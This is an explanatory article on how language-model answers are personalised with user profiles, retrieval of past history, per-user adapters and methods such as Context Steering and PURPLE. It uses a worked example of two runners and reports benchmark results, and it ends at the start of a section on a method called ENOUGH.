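# Personalising language-model answers with user preference profiles: profile prompting, retrieval and how to evaluate them

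## What does it mean to personalise a language model's answer?

Personalising a language model's answer means fitting it to the person who asked. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Without information about the person, the model gives much the same answer to everyone who types the same question. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names user profiles, dialogue histories and inferred preferences as sources of that information. It also describes how quickly commercial assistants have adopted persistent memory, which carries what a user has revealed from one conversation into the next.

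Personalising a language model's answer can change what it includes, what it puts first and how much it explains, but it should not change the facts. Suppose two people ask an assistant, "How should I start running?" Maya is 24, plays football on Sundays and has entered a 10-kilometre race nine weeks from now. Tom is 58, had a knee operation in the spring and has done no exercise for years, and his doctor wants his blood pressure down. Maya can use a week-by-week plan with distances and paces. Tom's answer needs to begin with whether his surgeon or physiotherapist has cleared him to run, then cover what he can do on a bicycle until they do, and after that suggest a few minutes of jogging broken up by walking. Swapping the two answers could injure Tom and would leave Maya unprepared. Both answers should still advise building up gradually, because that applies to any runner.

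### Prompts, tokens and embeddings

A language model bases its answer on what it learned in training and on its prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. The prompt contains the question, any earlier turns of the conversation and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service. Deployed assistants typically personalise answers by adding information about the user to the system prompt, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 530 people judged personalised and ordinary models.

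Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can work with at once, and Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory, separate from the text the model trained on. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Few people have typed that much to an assistant, so most users' whole record would fit. Including all of it may still not be worthwhile, since every token costs money and takes time to process.

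An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text or some other item. Items with related meanings have embeddings that are close together. Google's *Embeddings*, a lesson for beginners, places dishes on an imaginary scale of "sandwichness", where hot dog and shawarma are near each other and borscht is far away. Adding a second scale, for how much a dish resembles a dessert, separates apple strudel from the hot dog. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, few of which have a meaning anyone can name. Personalisation software can use embeddings to search a person's history quickly. It can compare the embedding of Tom's new question with those of everything he has asked before, and will probably find his question about knee swelling nearby. This search finds questions on similar subjects, but similarity is only a rough guide to what would improve the answer.

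### Notation

Let x be the question, M the model and y the answer. An unpersonalised answer is

y = M(x)

and a personalised answer is

y = M(x, P)

where P is the information about the user. Salemi and Zamani (2025), in *LaMP-QA*, a benchmark of questions that call for personal answers, write it the same way. The plain M(x) also serves as the no-personalisation baseline, the answer that any use of P has to beat.

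P can take different forms. The user history, H, is the raw record of what a person has asked, written or chosen before the current question. Full-history prompting sets P = H. Profile prompting sets P = s(H), where s turns the record into a short description of the person, called the user profile, though users can also write the profile themselves. Retrieval-based personalisation sets P = R(x, H, k), the k items of the history that a search program R ranks as most relevant to x. Only retrieval depends on the question x, so it gives the model different pieces of Tom's history when he asks about running than when he asks about tax, while his profile stays the same.

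### Stated preferences, inferred preferences and traits

*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) sorts user data by format: attributes and relationships, past dialogues, texts the person has written, and interactions such as film ratings. How a piece of information was learned matters more than its format when judging how far a model should rely on it.

Users state some preferences outright. In 2023, participants in the study that preceded *PRISM-X* wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. When 530 of them came back two years later, 92% agreed that their old statement still fitted, and the edits some made were mostly small. This stability is surprising, given that daily use of language models in the group had risen from 5% to 32%. But the statements were about AI behaviour in general, and a more specific preference, such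 as one about training for a race, might not last the season.

A system has to infer other preferences from behaviour. Maya has never written that she likes numbers, but she has asked for a table four times, so a system could conclude that she does. That conclusion could be wrong if all four tables were for her job. People are also warier of this kind of inference. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found six ways of personalising. Methods that rely on explicit input, such as stated preferences and ratings of answers, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that rely on inference from chat history, demographics or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Chat history scored in the middle because participants saw its usefulness but felt it took control away from them.

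Traits are facts about the person, such as age, gender or occupation. Sometimes a fact settles more than any preference could, as Tom's knee does. More often, inferring a preference from a trait means guessing from what similar people tend to want. In *PRISM-X*, prompts that held only demographic details earned a mean rating of 52 out of 100, against 59 for prompts that added a summary of the person's preferences and past conversations. This is consistent with demographics alone being a poor guide to taste, though the researchers considered the differences among their prompting conditions minor and pooled them for the main analysis. *VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on links between personality and preference, treats such population-level links as weak starting assumptions that should give way to anything the user has expressed, since the system would otherwise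 end up stereotyping.

### A lasting profile and the preference that matters now

A profile describes a person over months or years. Answering a question requires a small part of it, or something the profile implies without stating. Jiang and colleagues make this distinction by defining a profile as information that stays the same across all of a user's questions, and a preference as the constraints and aims that should govern the answer to one of them.

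Tom's profile might record that he is an accountant, eats no meat, likes short answers and has a healing knee. For the running question, the knee matters most, and his liking for short answers matters a little. If he asks how to get more iron, his diet matters. If he asks how many kilometres there are in 26 miles, the profile shouldn't affect the answer, except perhaps its length. So to produce M(x, P), the model has to work out from P and x together which preference applies, if any, and it can fail at this even when the profile is accurate.

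Inferring a preference gets harder as the evidence for it becomes less direct. Preferences stated in the profile are the easiest, followed by those a model can piece together from related remarks, such as Maya's requests for tables. Jiang and colleagues concentrate on a harder case, where the evidence and the preference concern different subjects. In their example, how a user talks about sport reveals something about their personality, which affects what advice would help when they are upset. A search for past messages about distress would miss the remarks about sport. The benchmark's conversations are synthetic, and its correct answers follow from average links between traits and strategies, so a low score shows that a model missed the pattern but does not show that it failed a real person.

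### Tailoring an answer or imitating a writer

Personalisation can mean writing *for* a person, to give them a reply they can use, or writing *as* a person, for example to draft an email that sounds like them. A user who types in clipped, misspelt fragments may want their emails to sound like that, but probably doesn't want medical advice in the same style.

Early benchmarks mostly tested the second activity, writing as the user would. The best known is *LaMP*, introduced by Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, which has seven tasks. Four ask the model to generate text, such as a headline or title, as the user would have written it. The other three are classification tasks, such as predicting which tag a user would give a film. *Fast and Accurate* (2026) describes the headline and tweet tasks as tests of whether a model captures a writer's stylistic patterns. In all seven tasks, the target is something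 the user would produce rather than something they would want to read. Salemi and Zamani built *LaMP-QA* to address this gap, arguing that information-seeking differs fundamentally from ghostwriting. Liu and colleagues exclude a third activity, role-play, in which the model takes on a character and the user's own needs are irrelevant.

The distinction affects how much we can rely on older results. Much of the evidence on which personalisation method works best comes from LaMP, and a method that is good at reproducing a person's headlines may not be especially good at answering their questions.

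### The alternatives to profiles and retrieval

Profile prompting and retrieval both compress the user's history before the model receives it, and both can lose information. Liu and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the detail that mattered and that retrieval may return irrelevant records. Two obvious alternatives are to give the model the whole history or to train the person's preferences into the model itself.

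**Full-history prompting** needs no summariser or search, and large context windows have made it feasible for most users, but it is slow. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured about 462 milliseconds per answer with the full history in the prompt, against 67 with a profile, 45 with retrieval and 32 with no personalisation. Results on quality conflict. In the same experiments, full history averaged 57.5% accuracy on LaMP's classification tasks, slightly ahead of a profile and well ahead of retrieval. Jiang and colleagues found that it helped on one of their tasks, judging whether a person's job matched their interests. It lowered accuracy on the other, choosing a way to help a distressed user, where models picked the intended strategy 18.4% of the time with the full history, 21.5% with no user information and 24.2%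 with a profile. This is probably because most of a long history is irrelevant to any one question, and the model has to find the useful part itself.

**Fine-tuning a model per user** means training it further on one person's data, which changes its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. To avoid storing a full copy of a large model for each user, researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the rest unchanged. The most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a large matrix W inside the model with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices specific to the user. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds nearly 17 million numbers, while B and A at a width of 8 hold about 65,000 in total. *SPRInG* (2026) estimates that an adapter for the whole model takes 6 to 12 megabytes, so storage is manageable. Training is a bigger problem because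 it has to be repeated for every user and again whenever that user's tastes change. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that most people supply too little data, which increases the risk of overfitting, where the adapter fits a few examples but misses the general preference.

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found that retrieval improved on the unpersonalised model by an average of 14.9% across LaMP's seven tasks, while per-user adapters improved on it by 1.1%. Adapters produced larger gains for users with more data. Tan and colleagues found the reverse ordering on LaMP's classification tasks, where adapters raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 56.8% and retrieval barely changed it. Given this disagreement, neither result can be treated as a general rule about adapters. Part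 of the difference may arise because Tan and colleagues' retriever supplied only two past items by default.

Per-user adapters are also becoming faster to produce and smaller to store. Tan and colleagues trained a second network that generates a user's adapter from a profile and a few retrieved items, 33 times faster than training one. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) found that separately trained adapters overlap heavily. They moved the common part into shared components, which left eight numbers per user, compared with 4.19 million in the private adapters they tested against. The shared system scored better on all six LaMP tasks they tried.

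The strongest evidence for changing the model comes from *PRISM-X*, because real people judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Shown four first responses to their own prompt, they chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, a model tuned on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5%, the generic model 22.0% and the generic model with a personal prompt 17.7%. Prompting did worse than no personalisation, but the prompted answers were also the shortest, and participants favoured longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, prompting's deficit in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The finding is also limited by the size of the models, which were small by current standards, with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Individual tuning did only slightly better than pooled tuning, so most of the benefit came from training on human preferences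 in general.

### Why prompts suit closed models and changing users

The most capable models are mostly closed, meaning that customers can send and receive text but cannot access the parameters. Customers therefore rarely have the access needed to train an adapter. According to Anthropic's glossary, the Claude API, the interface through which developers use the model, does not currently offer fine-tuning, although customers can ask about it. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations new to fine-tuning lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. A plain-text profile is not tied to one model, so a developer can use it straight away with a newer model or a competitor's.

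Text is also easy to change. When Tom's knee has healed, he or the system can delete one line, and the next answer will reflect the change. With an adapter, someone would have to train it again, and no one could find the knee injury by reading the file. Retrieval is similarly easy to update, since a new entry in the history becomes searchable as soon as the system stores it. However, old entries also stay in the history unless something removes them.

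Tan and colleagues object that this kind of prompting exposes personal data to a centralised model. If a provider hosts the model, every prompt that includes Tom's medical history sends it to the provider's servers, even when he only wants to convert miles to kilometres. An adapter on his own device could keep that history there, but only if he can get the model's parameters.

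## How is a user profile written and put into the prompt?

Profile prompting takes five steps. A developer collects evidence about the user, writes a profile from it or has a model write one, places the profile in the prompt, tells the model how to use it, and lets the model answer. The first two steps produce the profile, P = s(H), and the other three produce the answer, y = M(x, P).

Tom is an invented user. This spring, he asked whether it was normal for his knee to swell after walking to the shops, which exercise lowers blood pressure, how to make lentil soup without stock cubes, how to bake a gluten-free birthday cake for his daughter, and how a client should depreciate a van. He replied "shorter please" twice.

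**Collecting the evidence** requires choosing which sources to use and how much of the person's history to include. Kirk and colleagues combined demographic details, the person's own statement of preferences, and past conversations. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (Ju, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used only the 15 most recent items of each history. This keeps a profile current but would leave out an allergy Tom mentioned two years ago.

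The profile usually goes in the system prompt, where it applies to the whole conversation, or directly before the question. The exact position may not matter much. *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) moved the line "I am a working father" to different points in a 22-sentence prompt and got similar answers each time, though the test used one short line and an old model.

**The instruction** tells the model what the profile is for. *PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to base each personal touch on concrete evidence, avoid inferring abstract traits, and stay faithful to the current request. A developer might write in Tom's prompt, "Use these details only where they change the answer, and don't mention them otherwise."

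**Generating the answer** requires no extra components. The model reads the instruction, profile and question as one text, and every token it writes can depend on all of them. It may use the profile or ignore it, since this setup enforces neither.

### Four forms of the same profile

A developer could write Tom's profile as **structured attributes**:

> Age: 58. Occupation: accountant. Diet: vegetarian. Health: knee operation this spring, high blood pressure. Answer length: short.

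This form is compact and easy to check, and software can leave out the health field when Tom asks about tax. However, it can't hold information the designer didn't anticipate. The profile records that Tom had an operation, but not that his knee still swells when he walks to the shops.

Tom could instead write a **first-person narrative**:

> I'm 58 and haven't exercised in years. I had a knee operation in the spring and it still swells if I walk to the shops. My doctor wants my blood pressure down, so I'd like to get moving, but I don't want to undo the surgeon's work.

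Now the model has Tom's reason for running and the limit on it, which is most of what it needs for a good answer. But he wrote this with exercise in mind, so it no longer includes his diet or his preference for short answers.

A **list of stated preferences** is closer to a set of orders:

> Keep answers short. No meat in recipes. Don't assume I can do an exercise.

The model can follow these directly, and none of them is a guess. But they leave out the fact behind the third, Tom's knee problem, so the model can't take it into account if he asks whether to book a walking holiday.

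Finally, a model could read the history and write a **summary**:

> The user is a vegetarian accountant recovering from knee surgery who wants to lower his blood pressure. He prefers concise answers, follows a gluten-free diet and is anxious about his health.

The summary covers more of Tom's life than he would have bothered to write down. It also contains two mistakes, and nothing marks them as different from the true statements. The cake was for his daughter, and one question about a swollen knee is weak evidence of anxiety.

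Developers can combine these forms. *PersonaLens* (2025), a benchmark for conversational assistants, describes each simulated user with a demographic profile, a set of preferences and a plain-text summary of past interactions. A model generates the summary from the other two, following instructions to make it plausible for the user's demographics. As a result, the three parts of a profile are probably more consistent with each other than a real user's would be.

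### How a model summarises a history

*MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training personalised models, includes a summary prompt from one of its side experiments. The model receives a user's past writing and must write a complete report on the user's preferences for a named task, under six headings: choice of content, organisation, tone, terminology, sentence structure and level of detail. The report must be specific and based on evidence, and may not quote whole sentences. Software then cuts it to a fixed number of tokens.

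The model generates this report token by token, like any other text. It does not count the evidence for each claim or check the claims against the history afterwards, so asking for an "evidence-based" report does not ensure that the history supports each claim.

The wording of the prompt used to write a profile largely determines which details of the user's history it keeps. Five of Lai and colleagues' six headings concern how a person writes, so a profile of Tom made with their prompt would probably mention his clipped sentences but not his knee. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) takes Richardson and colleagues' prompt for summarising a researcher's interests and topics and adapts it to summarise whatever would help change the author's view. The two prompts would produce quite different profiles from the same history.

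Profiles can also be too vague. In a sample portrait from Kirk and colleagues, the user is a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles" and wants clarity and factual answers. Almost everyone wants the last two, so including them does little to help a model adapt. The memory prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation over repeated sessions, instructs the model to be as granular as possible, for example by writing "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue".

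That study's summaries are also cumulative. After each session, the model receives the previous summary and the latest conversation and merges them. This keeps the input short, but the model doesn't receive the older conversations again. If the first summary records that Tom is on a gluten-free diet, later ones will probably repeat it until he mentions eating bread.

One easy safeguard is to have the model list what is unclear about the user. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which builds simulated users for testing role-playing systems, has the model read 50 exchanges and write a profile that ends with the points on which the evidence is missing or contradictory. The model could then record Tom's diet as "vegetarian; gluten-free unclear".

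### Why some researchers train the summariser

A summariser that is only prompted gets no feedback on whether its profiles are useful, but training can supply it. The usual method rewards the summariser when its profile improves results on a task, which requires labelled examples for every task. BUMP, a method from Ju and colleagues, requires only the user histories.

BUMP hides the next item in a user's history and has the summariser write a profile from the 15 items before it. A second model, which stays fixed, then acts as judge. It sees the profile and nine items, of which one is the hidden item and eight belong to other people, and ranks them by how well they fit. It also does the reverse, ranking nine profiles by how well they fit the hidden item. In each direction the reward is

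reward = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

where r is the rank of the correct choice. First place earns 1, second place 0.63 and fourth place 0.43. The summariser writes eight profiles per user, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The two directions guard against different faults. A generic profile might fit the hidden item, but it would also fit other users' items, so the judge could not pick it out from eight others. An unusual detail might distinguish Tom from other users without helping to predict what he asks next. When Ju and colleagues removed either direction, almost every score got worse. They also had to penalise length, because a summariser trained this way learns to pad the profile with statements broad enough to make almost any item look plausible.

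The table shows accuracy for one LaMP task, film tagging, and ROUGE-1 for two LaMP writing tasks. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. BUMP+ is a version of BUMP that includes harder comparisons, such as profiles of similar users.

| Information given to the model | Film tags (%) | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| The 15 items themselves | 88.8 | 0.210 | 0.542 |
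| Profile by a small model, prompted | 71.3 | 0.183 | 0.520 |
| Profile by Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 88.0 | 0.195 | 0.526 |
| Profile by the small model, trained (BUMP+) | 89.9 | 0.199 | 0.536 |

Training greatly improved a model with 4 billion parameters and put it modestly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. On both writing tasks, however, every profile scored below the 15 raw items in the second row. The summariser saw the same items, so the shortfall is information lost in the summary. Ju and colleagues explain, convincingly, that a summary removes the user's wording, which the score rewards. They also write that BUMP+ beats the raw items on two further tasks, but in the scores they print it is slightly behind on both.

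Ju and colleagues fine-tuned the answering model on each task, so these scores show how much a model can gain from a profile once trained for the task. An assistant given a profile without this fine-tuning might gain less.

Raising the length threshold for profiles from 100 to 300 tokens improved every score, but raising it from 300 to 400 changed little and made some scores slightly worse.

### Choosing what to adapt for each question

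Most of Tom's profile is irrelevant to most of his questions, so a developer could split it into separate preferences and include only those that matter for the question. *PersonaFactor*, from October 2026, makes a related selection from 13 general ways in which an answer can fit a person, which are the same for every user. One, "constraint consistency", is whether the answer respects limits such as time, money, ability and risk. Others concern the user's goal, existing knowledge, values and preferred style. Details about Tom come from items that a search program retrieves from his history.

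To find the factors, Su and colleagues gave a model 66,018 examples, each with a user's history, a question and a personalised answer, and had it explain why the user would like the answer. Software grouped the resulting 186,253 reasons by similarity into 38 clusters, which the model merged into 13 factors. Two graduate students checked the reasons for 200 examples and judged 98% valid, but they could only check that a reason fitted the evidence because they couldn't ask the users.

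For each new question, the system removes one factor at a time and measures the effect. It first has the model write a draft y with all 13 factors in the prompt. The influence of a factor f is then

influence(f) = max(0, log p(y | all factors) − log p(y | all factors except f))

where p(y | …) is the probability the model gives to that same draft. Suppose the log-probability of Tom's running plan is −40 with everything included. Without "constraint consistency" it drops to −46, so that factor has an influence of 6. Without the factor for community identity it rises to −39.8, and the influence is zero. The system repeats the test on the model's own judgement of which factors are relevant, rescales both results and combines them, with 70% of the weight on the relevance judgement. It keeps factors that score at least 80% as high as the top one, provided their relevance passes a minimum.

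In one published case, a user asked whether they had to cite their own earlier paper. The user had once wanted an introduction to philosophy that used thought experiments rather than "big terms". The system selected three factors, including fit with the user's existing knowledge, and the model compared the earlier paper to bricks that the user had already made and was now building into a new wall. It is not known whether the user wanted this kind of comparison.

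Su and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on four benchmarks and four models, and it had the best score on every measure. These are the results on LaMP-QA, where an LLM judge scores the answers:

| Model | No user information | Retrieved history | History + all 13 factors | History + selected factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.492 | 0.650 | 0.742 | 0.758 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.435 | 0.575 | 0.591 | 0.614 |
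| Qwen3-8B | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.376 | 0.445 | 0.494 | 0.511 |

Selecting factors adds little here, between 0.009 and 0.023. On Qwen3-8B, selected factors beat the same number of randomly chosen ones by 0.008 to 0.017, depending on the subject. Selection mattered more on a benchmark of longer writing tasks, where it raised Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-1 score from 0.272 to 0.338. However, one of the published prompts also includes an instruction to reuse a close match from the user's history directly. This could raise ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, without making the text more useful.

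The removal test needs the model's probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Those models pick factors from a list instead. This worked for the two large models in the table, but when Su and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-8B, the LaMP-QA score fell to 0.403, below the score with retrieved history alone, so poorly chosen factors can be worse than none.

The selected factors gave the clearest advantage over retrieval alone when the history was short. Scores rose quickly with the first few history items and then levelled off. Two or three old questions reveal little about Tom, so a reminder to consider his limits and goals probably helps the model make the most of them. But the factors contain nothing about Tom, so some of the gain may come from prompting the model to write a more considerate answer for anybody. Running the same test with a mismatched profile would help separate this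 general effect from personalisation.

### Context Steering: turning the profile up or down

Context Steering changes how strongly the prompt's text affects the answer, whereas the methods so far change the text itself. Liu and colleagues treat it as a special case of profile prompting because it starts from a short, existing profile.

Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Context Steering calculates the scores twice, with and without the profile, and exaggerates the difference:

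score(t) = z(t | P, x) + λ [z(t | P, x) − z(t | x)]

Here t is a candidate token, z is its raw score, and λ is a multiplier that the developer sets. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary profile prompting, and setting it to −1 removes the profile's effect.

Suppose the model has written "You could start by" in reply to Tom, and consider three candidates for the next word, with invented scores. "Jogging" scores 5 without the profile and 4 with it. "Cycling" goes from 3 to 4.5. "Knee" goes from −5 to −2, since the profile mentions a knee, but it makes no sense in the sentence. At λ = 1, "cycling" gets 4.5 + 1 × (4.5 − 3) = 6. The probabilities are:

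| λ | jogging | cycling | knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| 0 | 38% | 62% | under 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 95% | under 1% |
| 3 | under 1% | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | under 1% | 8% | 92% |

Raising the multiplier λ at first makes the sensible word more likely. When λ gets too large, the most likely word is whichever one the profile boosted most, however unsuitable it was before the boost. He et al. saw this in practice and suggest keeping λ between −4 and 4. Outside that range, their model ran words together and mixed in fragments of other languages.

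In their user study, 15 people each rated 70 film descriptions for how personalised they were, and ratings rose with λ. But a more personalised answer can mislead. For a user who likes comedies, the highest setting produced a description of *Blade Runner 2049* that dwelt on its comic relief, although the film is sombre. Accuracy on a set of multiple-choice factual questions also fell slightly, by at most 4.6% at λ = 3.

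He et al. had a model rewrite tweets in a user's style, with 24 of the user's old tweets in the prompt instead of a short profile. ROUGE-1 was highest, at 0.42, when a negative setting (λ = −0.5) reduced the old tweets' influence. It was 0.39 with the tweets at normal strength and 0.40 with no influence from them. The researchers suspect that most of the old tweets were irrelevant and that reducing their influence reduced the noise.

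Context Steering roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to score each token twice. In its basic form it also amplifies the whole profile, so the false entry about Tom's gluten-free diet gains influence along with the entry about his knee. The Context Steering paper describes a version with a separate multiplier for each piece of context, but every extra piece adds another round of scoring.

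### The costs of a profile

A profile adds tokens to every question, including unrelated ones. A 300-token profile, the middle length that Ju and colleagues tested, adds 6,000 tokens a day for a user who asks 20 questions. That is still far fewer tokens than sending a long history each time, and because the profile stays the same, the system can write it once and reuse it. *PersonaFactor* reduces this advantage because it runs two tests for each of 13 factors, so the model has to do 26 extra scorings before it starts on the final answer.

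The effect of lost detail is harder to estimate. It was small when the task was tagging films and larger when the task depended on the user's own words. For question answering, it probably depends on the question. Knowing that Tom is "recovering from knee surgery" is enough to rule out a 10-kilometre plan, but a physiotherapist would also want to know about the swelling.

The third problem is that the model can infer preferences the user never stated. Su and colleagues tested a method in which the model read the question and the retrieved history, then wrote a list of personal factors on the spot. They instructed it to cite evidence for each factor and not to invent preferences. On LaMP-QA, all four models scored lower with these factors than with the retrieved history alone, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 0.650 to 0.594. Telling a model not to over-interpret a person evidently isn't enough.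 A profile at least stays the same long enough for someone to check it, and Tom would quickly spot the gluten-free diet if he were shown his.

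## How does retrieval choose which parts of a user's history the model sees?

For each question, retrieval picks a few records from the user's history and copies them into the prompt, whereas a fixed profile stays the same. The model then gets Tom's own words about his knee but nothing from most of his past conversations, so its answer depends heavily on which records the software picks.

Most work on this follows a pipeline that Salemi and colleagues introduced with LaMP in April 2023. The software turns the question into a search query, ranks the user's records against it, keeps the top k, builds a prompt from those records and the question, and has the model generate an answer. As a formula,

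y = M(φp(x, R(φq(x), H, k)))

Here φq turns the question into a search query for R, and φp combines the question and the retrieved records into one prompt. A record in LaMP usually contains an item and the user's response to it, such as a film description and the tag the user gave the film.

LaMP uses the question as the query, but a differently worded query can retrieve different records. For *IntPro*, a system that infers what a user is trying to do, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took lines from scripted dialogues and searched each character's earlier lines for one with the same intent. When the query was the line plus the conversation before it, the top four results included a match 27% of the time. This rose to 53% when the query was the line alone, and to 56% when it was a model's written guess at the speaker's intent. Including the conversation probably hurt retrieval because it added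 other subjects to the query.

Prompts are mostly built from templates. For film tagging, Salemi and colleagues wrote each record as a sentence giving a film's description and its tag, joined the sentences with "and", and put the new film at the end. Their model's input could hold 512 tokens. They reserved 256 for the question and divided the rest equally among the records. With four records (k = 4), each got 64 tokens, and the software trimmed any that were longer.

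### Matching words and matching meanings

BM25, a ranking formula that grew out of search research in the 1970s and 1980s, scores a record d by the words it shares with the query:

score(d) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, d)(a + 1) / [f(w, d) + a(1 − b + b|d|/L)]

The sum runs over the words w in the query. f(w, d) is the number of times w appears in the record, |d| is the record's length in words, and L is the average length of a record. The constant a, often 1.5, limits how much a record gains by repeating a word, and b, often 0.75, sets how much long records lose. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight. If n of the N records contain the word, then

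IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

Embedding-based ranking compares the query's embedding with each record's and puts the closest records first. It can match "running" with "jogging", which BM25 treats as unrelated words. LaMP uses Contriever, an embedding model from *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) trained without labels for which documents answer which queries.

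Suppose Tom's history contains the five records below, and he asks, "How should I start running?" The BM25 scores come from the formula, and the embedding similarities are invented.

| Record | BM25 | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| How do I start running after years without exercise? | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| I haven't exercised for years. Can I start running? | 2.9 | 0.85 |
| How should a client depreciate a van? | 2.5 | 0.10 |
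| Which exercise lowers blood pressure? | 0 | 0.52 |
| Is it normal for my knee to swell after walking to the shops? | 0 | 0.47 |

With k = 2, both methods pick the two questions about running. The model could learn from either one that Tom hasn't exercised for years, so the other adds nothing. Neither method picks the knee question, which would change the answer most. BM25 even ranks it below the van question, because the van question shares "how" and "should" with the new one. Search software often ignores such common words, and they would carry less weight in a longer history. The embeddings rank the van question correctly, but they retrieve the knee question only if k is at least 4.

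Choosing records by similarity still works much better than giving the model none. Salemi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a single record, using a small model fine-tuned for each task. When the task was to say which of two papers an author would cite, accuracy was 51.8% with no record, 59.8% with a random one from the author's history, 64.9% with one chosen by BM25 and 68.8% with one chosen by Contriever. No ranking method was best on every task. BM25 was better than Contriever for email subjects, and taking the most recent record beat both when the task was to predict a user's later film tags from earlier ones.

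For email subjects, giving the model any example of an email and its subject line, whoever wrote it, produced nearly half of the gain. Adding a random email from anyone in the dataset raised ROUGE-1 from 0.379 to 0.473, while adding BM25's choice from the sender's own emails raised it to 0.586.

### Why a relevant record may not be useful

A record's relevance is how closely it resembles the question, while its usefulness is how much it improves the answer when added to the prompt. Usefulness depends on what else the prompt contains. The second running question is highly relevant and would be useful on its own, but it adds nothing when the first is already in the prompt.

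A relevant record can also make an answer worse. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants relaxing films for Friday night. One past record mentions Friday night but shows a taste for suspense. Another is a better guide because it is about films to unwind with, even though it never mentions Friday. A third, about comedies to watch with young children, also seems helpful, but combining it with the second pushes the model towards family films.

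To select useful records, a system needs to measure whether they helped. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024), an early attempt, trained the retriever for personalisation and improved on the best earlier LaMP results by an average of 5.5%.

### PURPLE: learning which records to choose, and in what order

PURPLE, a method Yuan and colleagues released in January 2026, narrows 20 records retrieved by Contriever down to five. A small network takes the question and all 20 records together as input and gives each record a score between 0 and 1. Because the network compares the records with each other, it can learn to give a lower score to a record that repeats another.

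During training, PURPLE draws records one at a time without putting them back. A record's chance of being next is its share of the total score still in the pool. This is the Plackett-Luce model, and the probability of drawing the records p₁ to p_K in that order is

π(p₁, …, p_K) = ∏ₖ f(pₖ) / (S − Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ f(pⱼ))

where S is the sum of all the scores. Suppose only three of Tom's records are in the pool. The knee question scores 0.6, the first running question 0.3 and its near-duplicate 0.1, so S = 1. If PURPLE draws two, the probability of the knee question followed by the first running question is

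0.6/1 × 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.45

The probability of selecting the same two in the opposite order is 0.3/1 × 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.26. The two running questions are selected together, in either order, only about 8% of the time. The formula counts each order separately because reordering the same records can change a language model's answer.

PURPLE then needs to find out which draws were good. For each training example it has a reference answer y, such as the headline a journalist really wrote. The reward for a draw is the log-probability that the answering model gives to that reference answer with the drawn records in the prompt:

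reward = log p(y | p₁, …, p_K, x)

If the journalist's old headlines are full of puns, including them should make the real headline, with its pun, more probable. Five records from 20 can be arranged in 1,860,480 ways, far too many to test, so PURPLE samples 32 arrangements for each example. Training makes the sampled arrangements with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The answering model doesn't change. After training, PURPLE needs no reference answers and takes the five records with the highest scores.

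The experiments support judging records together. When Yuan and colleagues removed the part of the network that compares records, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.3% on citations and from 38.2% to 35.0% on film tags. Removing it made almost no difference for paper titles and tweets. Results were worse on every task when they used the final score, such as accuracy or ROUGE-1, as the reward instead of the log-probability. This makes sense because two selections can lead to the same wrong tag, and so earn the same score, even if one made the right tag much more likely.

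PURPLE has a modest advantage over plain retrieval. With Llama-3-70B, the largest model tested, it beat Contriever by 0.2 to 1 point out of 100 on the five LaMP tasks scored by accuracy or ROUGE-1, and slightly reduced the error on the sixth, product ratings. When people compared PURPLE's tweets with tweets based on records that another language model had ranked, they chose PURPLE's as closer to the user's persona in 57.2% of 250 pairs.

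### ENOUGH: adding records until they stop helping

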